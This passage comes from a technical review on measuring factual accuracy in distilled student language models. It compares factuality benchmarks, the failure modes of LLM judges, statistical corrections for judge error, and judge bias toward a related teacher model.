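| Tomas Wrede was born in 1874 | 0.83 |
| 1871 | 0.29 |
| I don't know | 0 |

The false sentence scores almost three times as high as an answer giving only the correct year. In a 50-word biography that otherwise matched the reference, the wrong year would lower the score only from 1 to 0.98.

Sengupta and colleagues say ROUGE-L can't detect hallucination, so they added an LLM judge. But they still used ROUGE-L to choose which training checkpoint of each student to keep, so they had selected the students for word overlap before measuring their factuality.

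### Comparing with a reference answer

The easiest job for a judge is to compare a short answer with a trusted one. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, each meant to have a single undisputed answer. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the student's answer, and returns one of three grades:

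- **Correct:** the answer contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- **Not attempted:** the answer doesn't fully give the reference answer but doesn't contradict it either.

If the reference for Wrede is 1871, then "1874, I think, but I'm not sure" counts as incorrect and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. "Around 1870" should also count as not attempted, because under the prompt a vague number neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

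To do this, the judge needs a correct reference but no prior knowledge of Wrede. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their questions have a problem, such as reputable sources that disagree.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about the founding of Colombian municipalities), corrected or dropped questions with conflicting sources, and favored harder questions. They gave many numerical reference answers an acceptable range. For the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 counts as correct.

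The revised grading prompt also changes what counts as an error. An answer that lists several candidates without choosing one, such as "1871 or 1874", counts as incorrect under the original prompt but as "not attempted" under the revised one. A student can therefore seem to hallucinate less simply because the developer switched prompts.

The judge also ignores anything beyond the direct answer, unless it contradicts the reference. A student that writes "1871, in Bergen, to a family of shipbuilders" gets full credit if the year is correct, even if it made up the city and the family.

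### Splitting a long answer into claims

A biography contains dozens of claims, and a single grade can't describe a text that is partly true. FActScore grades each claim separately. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A program then retrieves passages from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and a judge decides whether they support each fact. The score of a text $y$ is the share of its facts $A_y$ that the source $C$ supports:

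$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

If a student writes that Wrede was an engineer, built bridges and was born in 1874, and only the year is unsupported, the score is 67%.

A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answered. Leaving out abstentions can change the scores a lot. Min and colleagues report 58.3% for ChatGPT and 42.5% for the older InstructGPT, but ChatGPT abstained on 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT on only 0.5%. If abstentions counted as zero, the scores would be 50.0% and 42.3%, about half the original gap. The measure also ignores how much a text covers, so a student can score 100% by writing one correct sentence.

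SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. After splitting a response into individual facts, a language model rewrites each fact so it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "the film" with the title. It discards facts that are irrelevant to the question, writes search queries for the rest (five per fact by default) and decides whether the results support each one.

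*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares FActScore and SAFE. In one example, FActScore rejected a true statement about a film's director because the fact was on the film's Wikipedia page, not the page of the biography's subject. SAFE can find such facts, but in the paper's test it took about 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per text, compared with 40 seconds and $0.02 for FActScore.

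Splitting text into facts can also introduce errors. According to *VeriFact* (2025), FActScore processes one sentence at a time, so it produces many incomplete facts, such as a claim about "he" that doesn't name the person. SAFE produces fewer of these but sometimes changes a fact's meaning.

Length also affects this kind of score. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies, their own evaluator rated 94.5% of the facts as supported at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500 words. They attribute most of the drop to the model running out of facts it knows well. A student that has learned from its teacher to write long answers could therefore score lower than a control that knows no more but writes less, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length.

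### Checking against a supplied document

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* to measure faithfulness. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. A language model judge reads the prompt and the response, and fails the whole response if the prompt doesn't support every claim that needs support.

Passing a response only if every claim is supported is much stricter than FActScore, which measures the share of claims that are supported. If each claim a student makes has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the expected share of supported claims is 98%, but a response with 30 claims passes only about 55% of the time, because $0.98^{30}\approx 0.55$.

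A vague response could easily pass this check, so judges also decide whether the response does what the user asked. If the user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a response that says only that wind energy is clean but has challenges will fail, even though the document supports that claim.

When a language model grades a summary against its source document, it should check whether the document supports the summary, even if the document is wrong. A summary of a pupil's essay on Confucius should therefore fail if it silently corrects the essay's mistakes. A high score is also little evidence of what a student model remembers, because the student can copy facts such as a person's birth year from the document.

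### One score from 0 to 100

GPT-5-Mini, the judge that Sengupta and colleagues used for CaRE-KD, receives an instruction, a reference answer and the student's answer, and returns a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The prompt defines five bands:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 90–100 | All factual claims are correct and consistent with the reference |
| 70–89 | Mostly correct, with minor inaccuracies |
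| 40–69 | At least one substantive error or unsupported claim |
| 10–39 | Largely incorrect, with multiple false claims |
| 0–9 | Irrelevant, entirely made up, or a refusal |

The judge model scored each answer three times, and the scores were averaged. The smallest GPT-2 student trained with CaRE-KD averaged 21.0 across four test sets.

A score of 21 is in the band for largely incorrect answers. It doesn't mean that 21% of the student's claims were true, because the judge doesn't count claims. A biography with 20 claims, 16 of them true, would have a FActScore of 80%, but the judge could put it in the 40–69 band or lower because of its four errors.

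The average also doesn't show how the scores are spread. A student would average about 21 if every answer was largely incorrect and scored 21, or if 15% of its answers were almost entirely right and scored 95 while the rest were useless and scored 8.

The bands are hard to apply to short answers. If the student gives 1874 as Wrede's birth year, the judge could treat this as a minor numerical slip, a substantive error or a largely incorrect answer. "I don't know" is a refusal, so it scores 0–9. A student that guesses will therefore probably score higher than one that abstains, even if every guess is wrong.

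The reference answers can be wrong too. Those for three sets of chat prompts (AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraFeedback) come from text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two old OpenAI models. A student could lose points for contradicting a hallucination in the reference.

The score can still help compare students that answered the same questions, were graded by the same judge, and abstained about equally often. But a gain of one or two points can't be converted into a number of falsehoods avoided.

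### Does a student that guesses more know more?

Suppose two students answer the same 100 questions, and a judge grades them as in SimpleQA.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong | 35 | 55 |
| Abstained | 25 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 45% |
| Accuracy when attempting | 53% | 45% |
| F-score | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| Right minus wrong | +5 | −10 |

B has the higher accuracy. A is more accurate when it attempts an answer, because it got 40 of 75 right. The F-score, the harmonic mean of these two measures, is almost the same for both. A is well ahead on right minus wrong, which is the main score on AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as

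$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

where $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers.

Which of these students is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, A scores $40-35\lambda$ and B scores $45-55\lambda$, so A is better whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.25. For most factual uses, a false answer probably does at least a quarter as much harm as a true one does good.

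The two students may know the same facts. If A had guessed on the 25 questions it skipped and got five right, its results would be identical to B's. Distillation from a teacher that never abstains could by itself change a student's results from A's to B's. Accuracy would rise by five points although the student had learned no new facts, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the 20 new false answers. Teaching a student to abstain can lower its accuracy without any loss of knowledge.

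A developer should report right, wrong and abstained answers separately. It would also help to run the test twice, once allowing the students to abstain and once telling them to always give a best guess. The run with forced guesses compares the students' knowledge more fairly, while the other measures how often each student answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

The F-score is a poor substitute for the separate counts. With $n$ abstentions, it equals $2c/(2c+2i+n)$. Wei and colleagues warn that it rewards any guess with at least a 50% chance of being right, but the formula implies a lower threshold, about half the student's current F-score. That threshold is about 23% for Student A and just over 5% for a student with an F-score of 10%.

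Two models can have nearly the same F-score but very different error rates. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues report F-scores of 28.3% for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older models. Opus 4 got 19% of the questions right and 16% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Gemini got 28% right and 69% wrong.

Scoring a model by its right answers minus its wrong ones also has a weakness. A model that always abstains scores zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

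### Which benchmarks suit small students?

Most of these benchmarks remain in use, but several have changed. The AFCS experiments in 2026 used SimpleQA Verified, which is a meaningful test only for models without search tools, because models with them answer nearly every question correctly. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) modified SAFE for medical and legal questions.

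*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) made FACTS Grounding part of a larger suite and replaced its three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so scores from before and after aren't directly comparable. The highest grounding score in the paper was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Progress has been fastest on AA-Omniscience. The best score was 4.8 when the benchmark launched in November 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* later listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 44. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

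Benchmarks that are hard enough for leading models tend to be too hard for small students. Wei and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models had got wrong. Late in the process, they replaced a GPT-4 model among the four with GPT-3.5 to make some questions easier for small models, but GPT-4o-mini still got only 8.6% right. In the AFCS experiments, models with 7 billion parameters scored 4–6% on SimpleQA Verified. At 5% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, which can easily hide a real improvement.

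FACTS Parametric, the part of the FACTS suite that tests recall, is an even worse fit. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed to answer correctly, so a small student is likely to fail nearly all of them.

AA-Omniscience is also difficult, and a small model's hallucination rate on it can be misleading. Artificial Analysis once listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have abstained on almost every question it couldn't answer.

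TriviaQA suits small students better than SimpleQA does, though it is too easy to separate leading models. The distilled reasoning models that Yao and colleagues tested scored 47–75% on TriviaQA and 4–17% on SimpleQA. A developer can grade TriviaQA with a SimpleQA-style prompt, which counts abstentions separately and doesn't penalize a student for answering in a full sentence. FActScore also works for small students if their texts are of similar length. FACTS Grounding is less suitable because its documents average 2,500 tokens, and GPT-2, for example, can read only 1,024 at a time.

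None of these benchmarks targets the errors of a particular teacher. To measure inherited errors, a developer could collect questions that the teacher answers falsely and run a SimpleQA-style judge twice on each of the student's answers, first with the true answer as the reference and then with the teacher's false one. If the student repeated the teacher's false answer, the judge would mark it "incorrect" in the first run and "correct" in the second. Comparing how often the student and a control give such answers would then give the inherited-error rate.

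## When do LLM judges get facts wrong, and can the score be corrected?

Without a reference answer, an LLM judge has to rely on its training to check when Tomas Wrede was born. If it is also biased toward 1874, it may accept that false year and reject the true one.

Judges and teachers are both language models, so a judge often doesn't know the obscure facts on which a teacher hallucinates. This is the most serious way a judge can fail when measuring a student's factuality.

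### Grading without a reference

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested judges on subjects such as business and finance. One question in the released data is how the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership differ, and answers to it are hard to grade without knowing some accounting. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the paper, human annotators labeled 1,200 model responses, and the judges graded poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The judges agreed much more with the annotators when given reference answers written by people.

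The models in that study are now several generations old, and a current judge could answer more of the questions. But a better judge would still have the same problem with more obscure facts, where small students make many of their errors.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the judge the same and changed what they showed it. The table gives the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is the average of the share of errors it flagged and the share of correct items it did not flag. Guessing scores 50%.

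| Shown with the output | Short answers (HaluEval) | News summaries (FRANK) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reference nor source | 64.5% | 56.5% |
| Reference only | 91.9% | 55.2% |
| Source only | 85.2% | 76.9% |
| Both | 90.3% | 61.8% |

A reference answer helped the judge a lot on short questions but hurt it on summaries. An article can have many correct summaries, and the judge tended to flag true sentences that the reference summary left out. It flagged 31% of the correct sentences when given only the article and 70% when the reference was added. A developer should therefore give the judge a reference answer for short questions, such as birth years, and only the source text for summaries.

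The judge also flagged 54% of the correct short answers when it saw the question, compared with 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompts the judge to generate its own answer, which it then uses as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but the explanation fits the Wrede case well, since a judge whose own answer was 1874 would reject 1871.

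Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing source. On 1,100 claims from another benchmark, three judges scored 56.5–58.7% without the source document and 77.5–79.5% with it, although the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. But this benchmark tests faithfulness. Its labels record whether a particular document supports a claim, and a judge can't work out from general knowledge what an unseen document contains. On birth years, a stronger judge should do better because it has learned more of them.

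### Searching or declining to grade

A judge without a reference can look up the answer, as SAFE does for every claim. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge search only when it is unsure. The judge first gives a verdict from memory, and the program measures the entropy of its probabilities at that point. If the entropy is too high, the program adds the top three web search results to the prompt and asks again. If the entropy is still too high, the judge gives no verdict and leaves the answer for a person to judge.

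The developer sets the two entropy limits using answers already known to be right or wrong. The limits must keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen level, after allowing for sampling error. For example, if 12 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 19%, just below a chosen level of 20%.

The table shows how many answers a Qwen3-14B judge graded at that limit.

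| Student model and test | From memory only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 14% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 15% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 35% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TriviaQA | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Natural Questions | 12% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, PopQA | 15% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, HotpotQA | 24% | 53% |

Search clearly helps, but one wrong verdict in five is a lot. When Badshah and colleagues lowered the limit on wrong verdicts to 5%, none of their four judges graded more than about a fifth of the answers on any test. All four were small (4 to 14 billion parameters), and a current leading model with search would surely do much better.

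The 100% on PopQA is also less impressive than it looks. In the AFCS experiments, a 7-billion-parameter base model got about 23% of PopQA questions right. A judge that marked every one of its answers wrong would err on only 23% of them but be useless for measuring factuality. An overall error rate counts accepting a false answer and rejecting a true one as the same kind of error.

The answers that an LLM judge declines to grade probably concern the more obscure facts, so a student's accuracy on the graded answers will tend to overstate its accuracy on the whole test. The developer needs people to grade the ungraded answers, or at least a random sample of them.

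Search can also mislead a judge. Badshah and colleagues found that search results made their judges less certain in 14–29% of cases. When Kumar and colleagues gave their judge the source for a different question, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A search for an obscure engineer could easily return a page about someone else with the same surname.

### How much does the choice of judge matter?

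Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges on the same sets of answers. Four were Qwen3 models of increasing size and four were successive releases of MiniMax M2. Two more models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as comparisons. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the human labels.

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
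|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately tricky pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (user preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical questions) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

No judge was best on every test, and a model almost twenty times larger than another did slightly worse on two of them. None of the four MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before it. A developer who upgrades the judge halfway through a project can't compare the new scores with the old ones, and shouldn't assume the new ones are more accurate.

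On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 judge changed its verdict on 32% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, and the newest MiniMax judge still did so on 14.7%. This order effect applies to any comparison in which a judge picks the better of two students' answers, but not to a SimpleQA-style judge, which sees one student answer at a time.

Asking the same judge several times helps very little. If a judge is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right about 90% of the time. But Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation between repeated verdicts at 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar. By their formula, with a correlation of 0.95, the majority is right only about 75% of the time. Five votes raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.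 Averaging three scores from one judge, as Sengupta and colleagues did for CaRE-KD, therefore probably removes little of its error.

Three of these four tests measure preference between answers, and only the 200 technical questions come close to measuring factuality. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) included a 68-item test of factual correctness against a reference. They tried 37 models with five kinds of prompt on eight tasks, mostly about harmful content, and found that the best prompt depended heavily on the model. Their models, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, are out of date, and a single person labeled all 534 items.

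The first test was whether a judge could produce a verdict that a program can read. Seven of the 37 models failed it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out a closing bracket. If the program counts an unreadable verdict as "incorrect", a formatting problem in the judge lowers the student's factuality score.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge can contradict itself. Judges scored answers from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The scores and comparisons conflicted for 23.3% of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and 28.0% with GPT-4o. The comparisons also conflicted with one another. In 15.2% of groups of five answers, Llama-3.1-70B either preferred A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, or called A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C.

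The first of these figures overstates the problem. Wang and colleagues count a conflict whenever two answers get the same score but the judge prefers one of them. This will happen often on a five-point scale, even if the judge isn't confused, because one answer can be slightly better than another when both deserve a 4.

To address this, Wang and colleagues use more of the information in the judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 5, and gives another answer 60% for 4 and 40% for 3. Both answers get a 4 if only the most likely score is used, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang and colleagues use expected scores on a 100-point scale, and for comparisons they add up the judge's probabilities from both orders of the answers. With Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell to 14.9%, and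 inconsistent groups of five fell to 4.4%.

A judge can make the same mistake every time, and greater consistency did little for accuracy. The share of Llama-3.1-70B's comparisons that matched the human-checked result rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

A Llama student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a conflict rate of 58.8% as a judge, compared with 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. This matters for developers who want to use a distilled model as the judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement training on math damaged the student's judging, but it learned from R1's written solutions, so distillation itself may be the cause. Newer models have replaced all of these judges, and the prompts come from general chat benchmarks, so the rates for a current judge of factual answers could be very different.

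In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have paid too much attention to the consistency of LLM judges. In measurement theory, a reliable measure gives similar results when repeated, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. The distinction resembles the one between sampling noise and systematic error in a teacher. Chehbouni and colleagues question four common assumptions: that LLM judges can stand in for people, evaluate capably, scale well and save money.

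Researchers test LLM judges against human ratings, such as those in SummEval, a popular set of rated summaries. SummEval defines fluency and uses a scale of 1 to 5, but papers that tested LLM judges on it used other definitions, or none, and scales from 1–3 to 1–100. A high correlation with the human ratings is hard to interpret if the judge and the people were answering different questions.

The paper by Chehbouni and colleagues is a critique and reports no new experiment. Its argument is weaker for a birth year, which annotators can check, than for a 0–100 factuality score, which requires them to decide what counts as a "minor inaccuracy". The paper also cites evidence that judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. If judges also confuse fluency with factuality, they will favor students that have learned their teacher's style but not its knowledge.

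### Correcting the score

A developer can often correct a student's overall score without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Rogan and Gladen proposed the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models.

It needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge marks as right, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. If $\theta$ is the true share of right answers, the share $p$ that the judge marks as right is

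$$p=\theta\cdot\mathrm{Se}+(1-\theta)(1-\mathrm{Sp})$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true share:

$$\theta=\frac{p+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and marks 60% of a student's answers as right. The true rate is $(0.60+0.80-1)/(0.95+0.80-1)=0.40/0.75$, or 53.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 533 are right, and the judge accepts 507 of them. It also accepts 93 of the 467 wrong ones, which brings the total to 600. (The formula assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, so the developer should count abstentions separately first.)

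Even a good judge can badly distort a weak student's score. If a student gets 5% of hard questions right, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the judge will mark 9.5% of the answers as right, and half of those will be false.

### Why each student needs its own error rates

Suppose a second student is also 53.3% accurate, but its wrong answers are less plausible (for example, 1574 where the first student gives 1874), so the judge catches 90% of its errors instead of 80%. The judge marks 55.3% of the second student's answers as right, compared with 60% for the first, and this gap of nearly five points comes entirely from the judge's errors.

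Correcting both scores with the first student's error rates makes this worse. The second student's corrected score would be $(0.553+0.80-1)/0.75$, or 47.1%, so the gap would grow from 4.7 points to 6.2. Using the second student's specificity of 0.90 instead gives the right answer, 53.3%.

This matters for distillation because a student that copies a fluent teacher may well make more plausible mistakes than a control trained another way. The judge would then score the distilled student higher even if the two were equally accurate. (A judge related to the teacher could add to this bias.)

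In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same problem with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on math and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points; a negative number means Qwen 2.5 appears to be ahead.

| Estimate | Biology, Mistral | Biology, Gemma 4 | Math, Mistral | Math, Gemma 4 |
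|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

In biology, the raw scores ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake at least roughly twice as large. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but with Mistral as the judge, the 95% interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful.

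The interval is so wide because the formula divides by $\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$, which Fiedler calls $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so the correction is least precise for the least accurate judges, whose scores need it most. For Gemma 3's biology answers, Mistral's $J$ was only about 0.09, so the formula multiplied any error in the observed score by about eleven. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which can be doubled and reduced by one to get $J$. Their best judge without a source had a $J$ of about 0.17, and their best judge with one had about 0.59.

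PPI++ handles a weak judge better. It starts from the share of right answers in a sample that people have checked, then adjusts it using the judge's scores. Suppose people check 200 of a student's answers and find 52% right, while the judge marks 58% of the same answers and 60% of the whole test as right. PPI++ adds a fraction of the two-point difference between the judge's scores. With the error rates in the first example, the fraction is about 0.78 and the estimate is 53.6%. If the judge is nearly useless, the fraction shrinks toward zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. Even so, PPI++ overstated Gemma 3's lead in biology by about ten points.

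The correction doesn't require students to be equally accurate, but the judge must treat right answers consistently across students, and wrong answers too. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the correction with different shares of right answers in the checked sample and the test, and the average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

Correcting a judge's scores with measured error rates assumes that those rates also apply to the data being corrected, and researchers don't always check this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. The researchers estimated its sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8% from 164 pairs, then used those rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 pairs compared two human reviewers, but none of the 164 did. The paper acknowledges that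 it didn't test whether the rates apply to those comparisons.

### How many answers do people need to check?

With 200 human-checked answers, 2,000 judged ones and the error rates from the first example, the formula has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The human labels alone would give 6.9, so the judge's scores barely reduce it. PPI++ combines the human labels with the judge's scores and lowers the margin to about 4.7. For the difference between two students, each with its own 200 checked answers, the PPI++ margin would be about 6.7 points, which is larger than the false gap in the example.

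*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports this problem with real data. When it corrected the two sides of a comparison separately, the interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. The paper concludes that the corrected result can't support a headline claim.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more out of a small number of labels. They use the checked answers to estimate 75% intervals for the judge's error rates, rather than fixing each rate at a single value. Within those bounds, they look for the combination of true rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explains all the labels. If the judge caught 74 of a student's 93 wrong answers, its specificity would be bounded between about 74% and 84%. If it also marked 60% of all answers correct and had a sensitivity of 95%, the true rate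 could be anywhere from 49% to 56%.

This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Setting separate bounds for answers on which the judge is more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. In the example, those reductions would cut the margin of error from 4.7 points to about 4.5 and 4.0 points, respectively. The tests covered toxic comments and unsafe responses, with Llama 3 models as judges, so the gains for factual answers are unknown.

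With this method, a developer still has to check each student's answers. The first student's bounds on specificity, 74–84%, exclude the second student's 90%, so using them for both would bias the comparison. Shen and colleagues prove that, for fixed error rates, having the judge grade more answers doesn't remove such a bias. They also show that the error rate for the more common kind of answer matters most. A small student gets most hard factual questions wrong, so the developer should have people check plenty of its wrong answers to estimate specificity precisely.

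For short factual questions, writing reference answers is probably a better use of human effort than checking a student's answers. Checking 200 answers from one student gives error rates for only that student, so the developer has to repeat the work for the next one. A set of 200 reference answers can be reused for every student, and the judge can compare answers with the references instead of relying on its own knowledge for details such as birth dates.

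## What if the judge is related to the teacher?

Developers often use the same leading model to write a student's training answers and to grade the student afterward. A judge is related to the teacher if it is the same model, if one descends from the other, or if both belong to the same model family. Such a judge may prefer the student's writing because it resembles the teacher's. It may also accept the student's false claims because the judge makes the same mistakes as the teacher.

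These problems need different remedies. Rewriting the student's answers in a neutral style might remove the judge's preference for the teacher's style, but a judge that also gives 1874 as Tomas Wrede's birth year would still accept that year.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges prefer a related student's writing in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a student on each set of answers. The students were Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They used versions without instruction training because that training might already have exposed the students to another model's text. The three teachers then judged two students' answers at a time on two sets of chat prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

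The preference leakage score compares two judges, each of which taught one of the two students. Each judge gives each student a win rate. For each student, the win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of its two win rates by some percentage, and the score is the mean of these percentages for the two students. If each student gets a 60% win rate from its own teacher and 40% from the other judge, its average is 50% and the score is 20%.

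With GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. For two evenly matched students, 23.6% corresponds to a split of about 62% to 38%. The scores were 16.4% and 21.9% with Llama and Gemini as the judges, but only −0.1% and 1.7% with GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased, because the score only measures differences between the judges and can't detect a preference they share.

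Li and colleagues then varied how the judges were related to the teachers, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's text, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's text, then given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo judging for GPT-4o, for example) | 8.9% |
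| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging for GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after an extra generation of training. It was much weaker between models in the same family, but the judges in the last row were also older and less capable. Their verdicts may have been noisier, which would also lower the score, so the 2.8% may not be entirely due to the more distant relation.

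The smallest students in each family had the highest scores, which matters because distillation usually aims to produce a small student. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur in the training text, such as its format. The score also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no safe threshold.

The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small BERT classifier picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. The students' text therefore carries traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

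But paraphrasing didn't help in a test against human judgments. Li and colleagues collected comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, and defined error bias as how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student minus how often it wrongly preferred the other model. Error bias was 17.8 without paraphrasing and 18.7 with it. Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from a separate set of examples and adjusts for it, reduced error bias to 7.3.

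The score was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as math, and higher on programming and writing. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but the results contradict it.) A question about a birth year also has a definite answer, so preference leakage probably has little effect on a SimpleQA-style grade. It could matter more for a factuality score from 0 to 100, where the judge has to decide how serious each error is.

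*Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared judges on the same candidates and found that judges from every model family tested gave extra support to candidates from their own family. On average, judges assigned each token of same-family text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the extra support by 61%, which suggests that it is one cause of the preference. The same mechanism could affect judgments of fact, because a judge that assigns high probability to the teacher's phrasing may also assign high probability to its false dates.

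### Does a judge prefer its own wrong answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers over another model's. Some of it is justified, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the justified part by using questions with checkable answers. Stronger judges preferred themselves more often and were mostly right to. But Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 73% of the time on MMLU questions that it got wrong and the other model got right.

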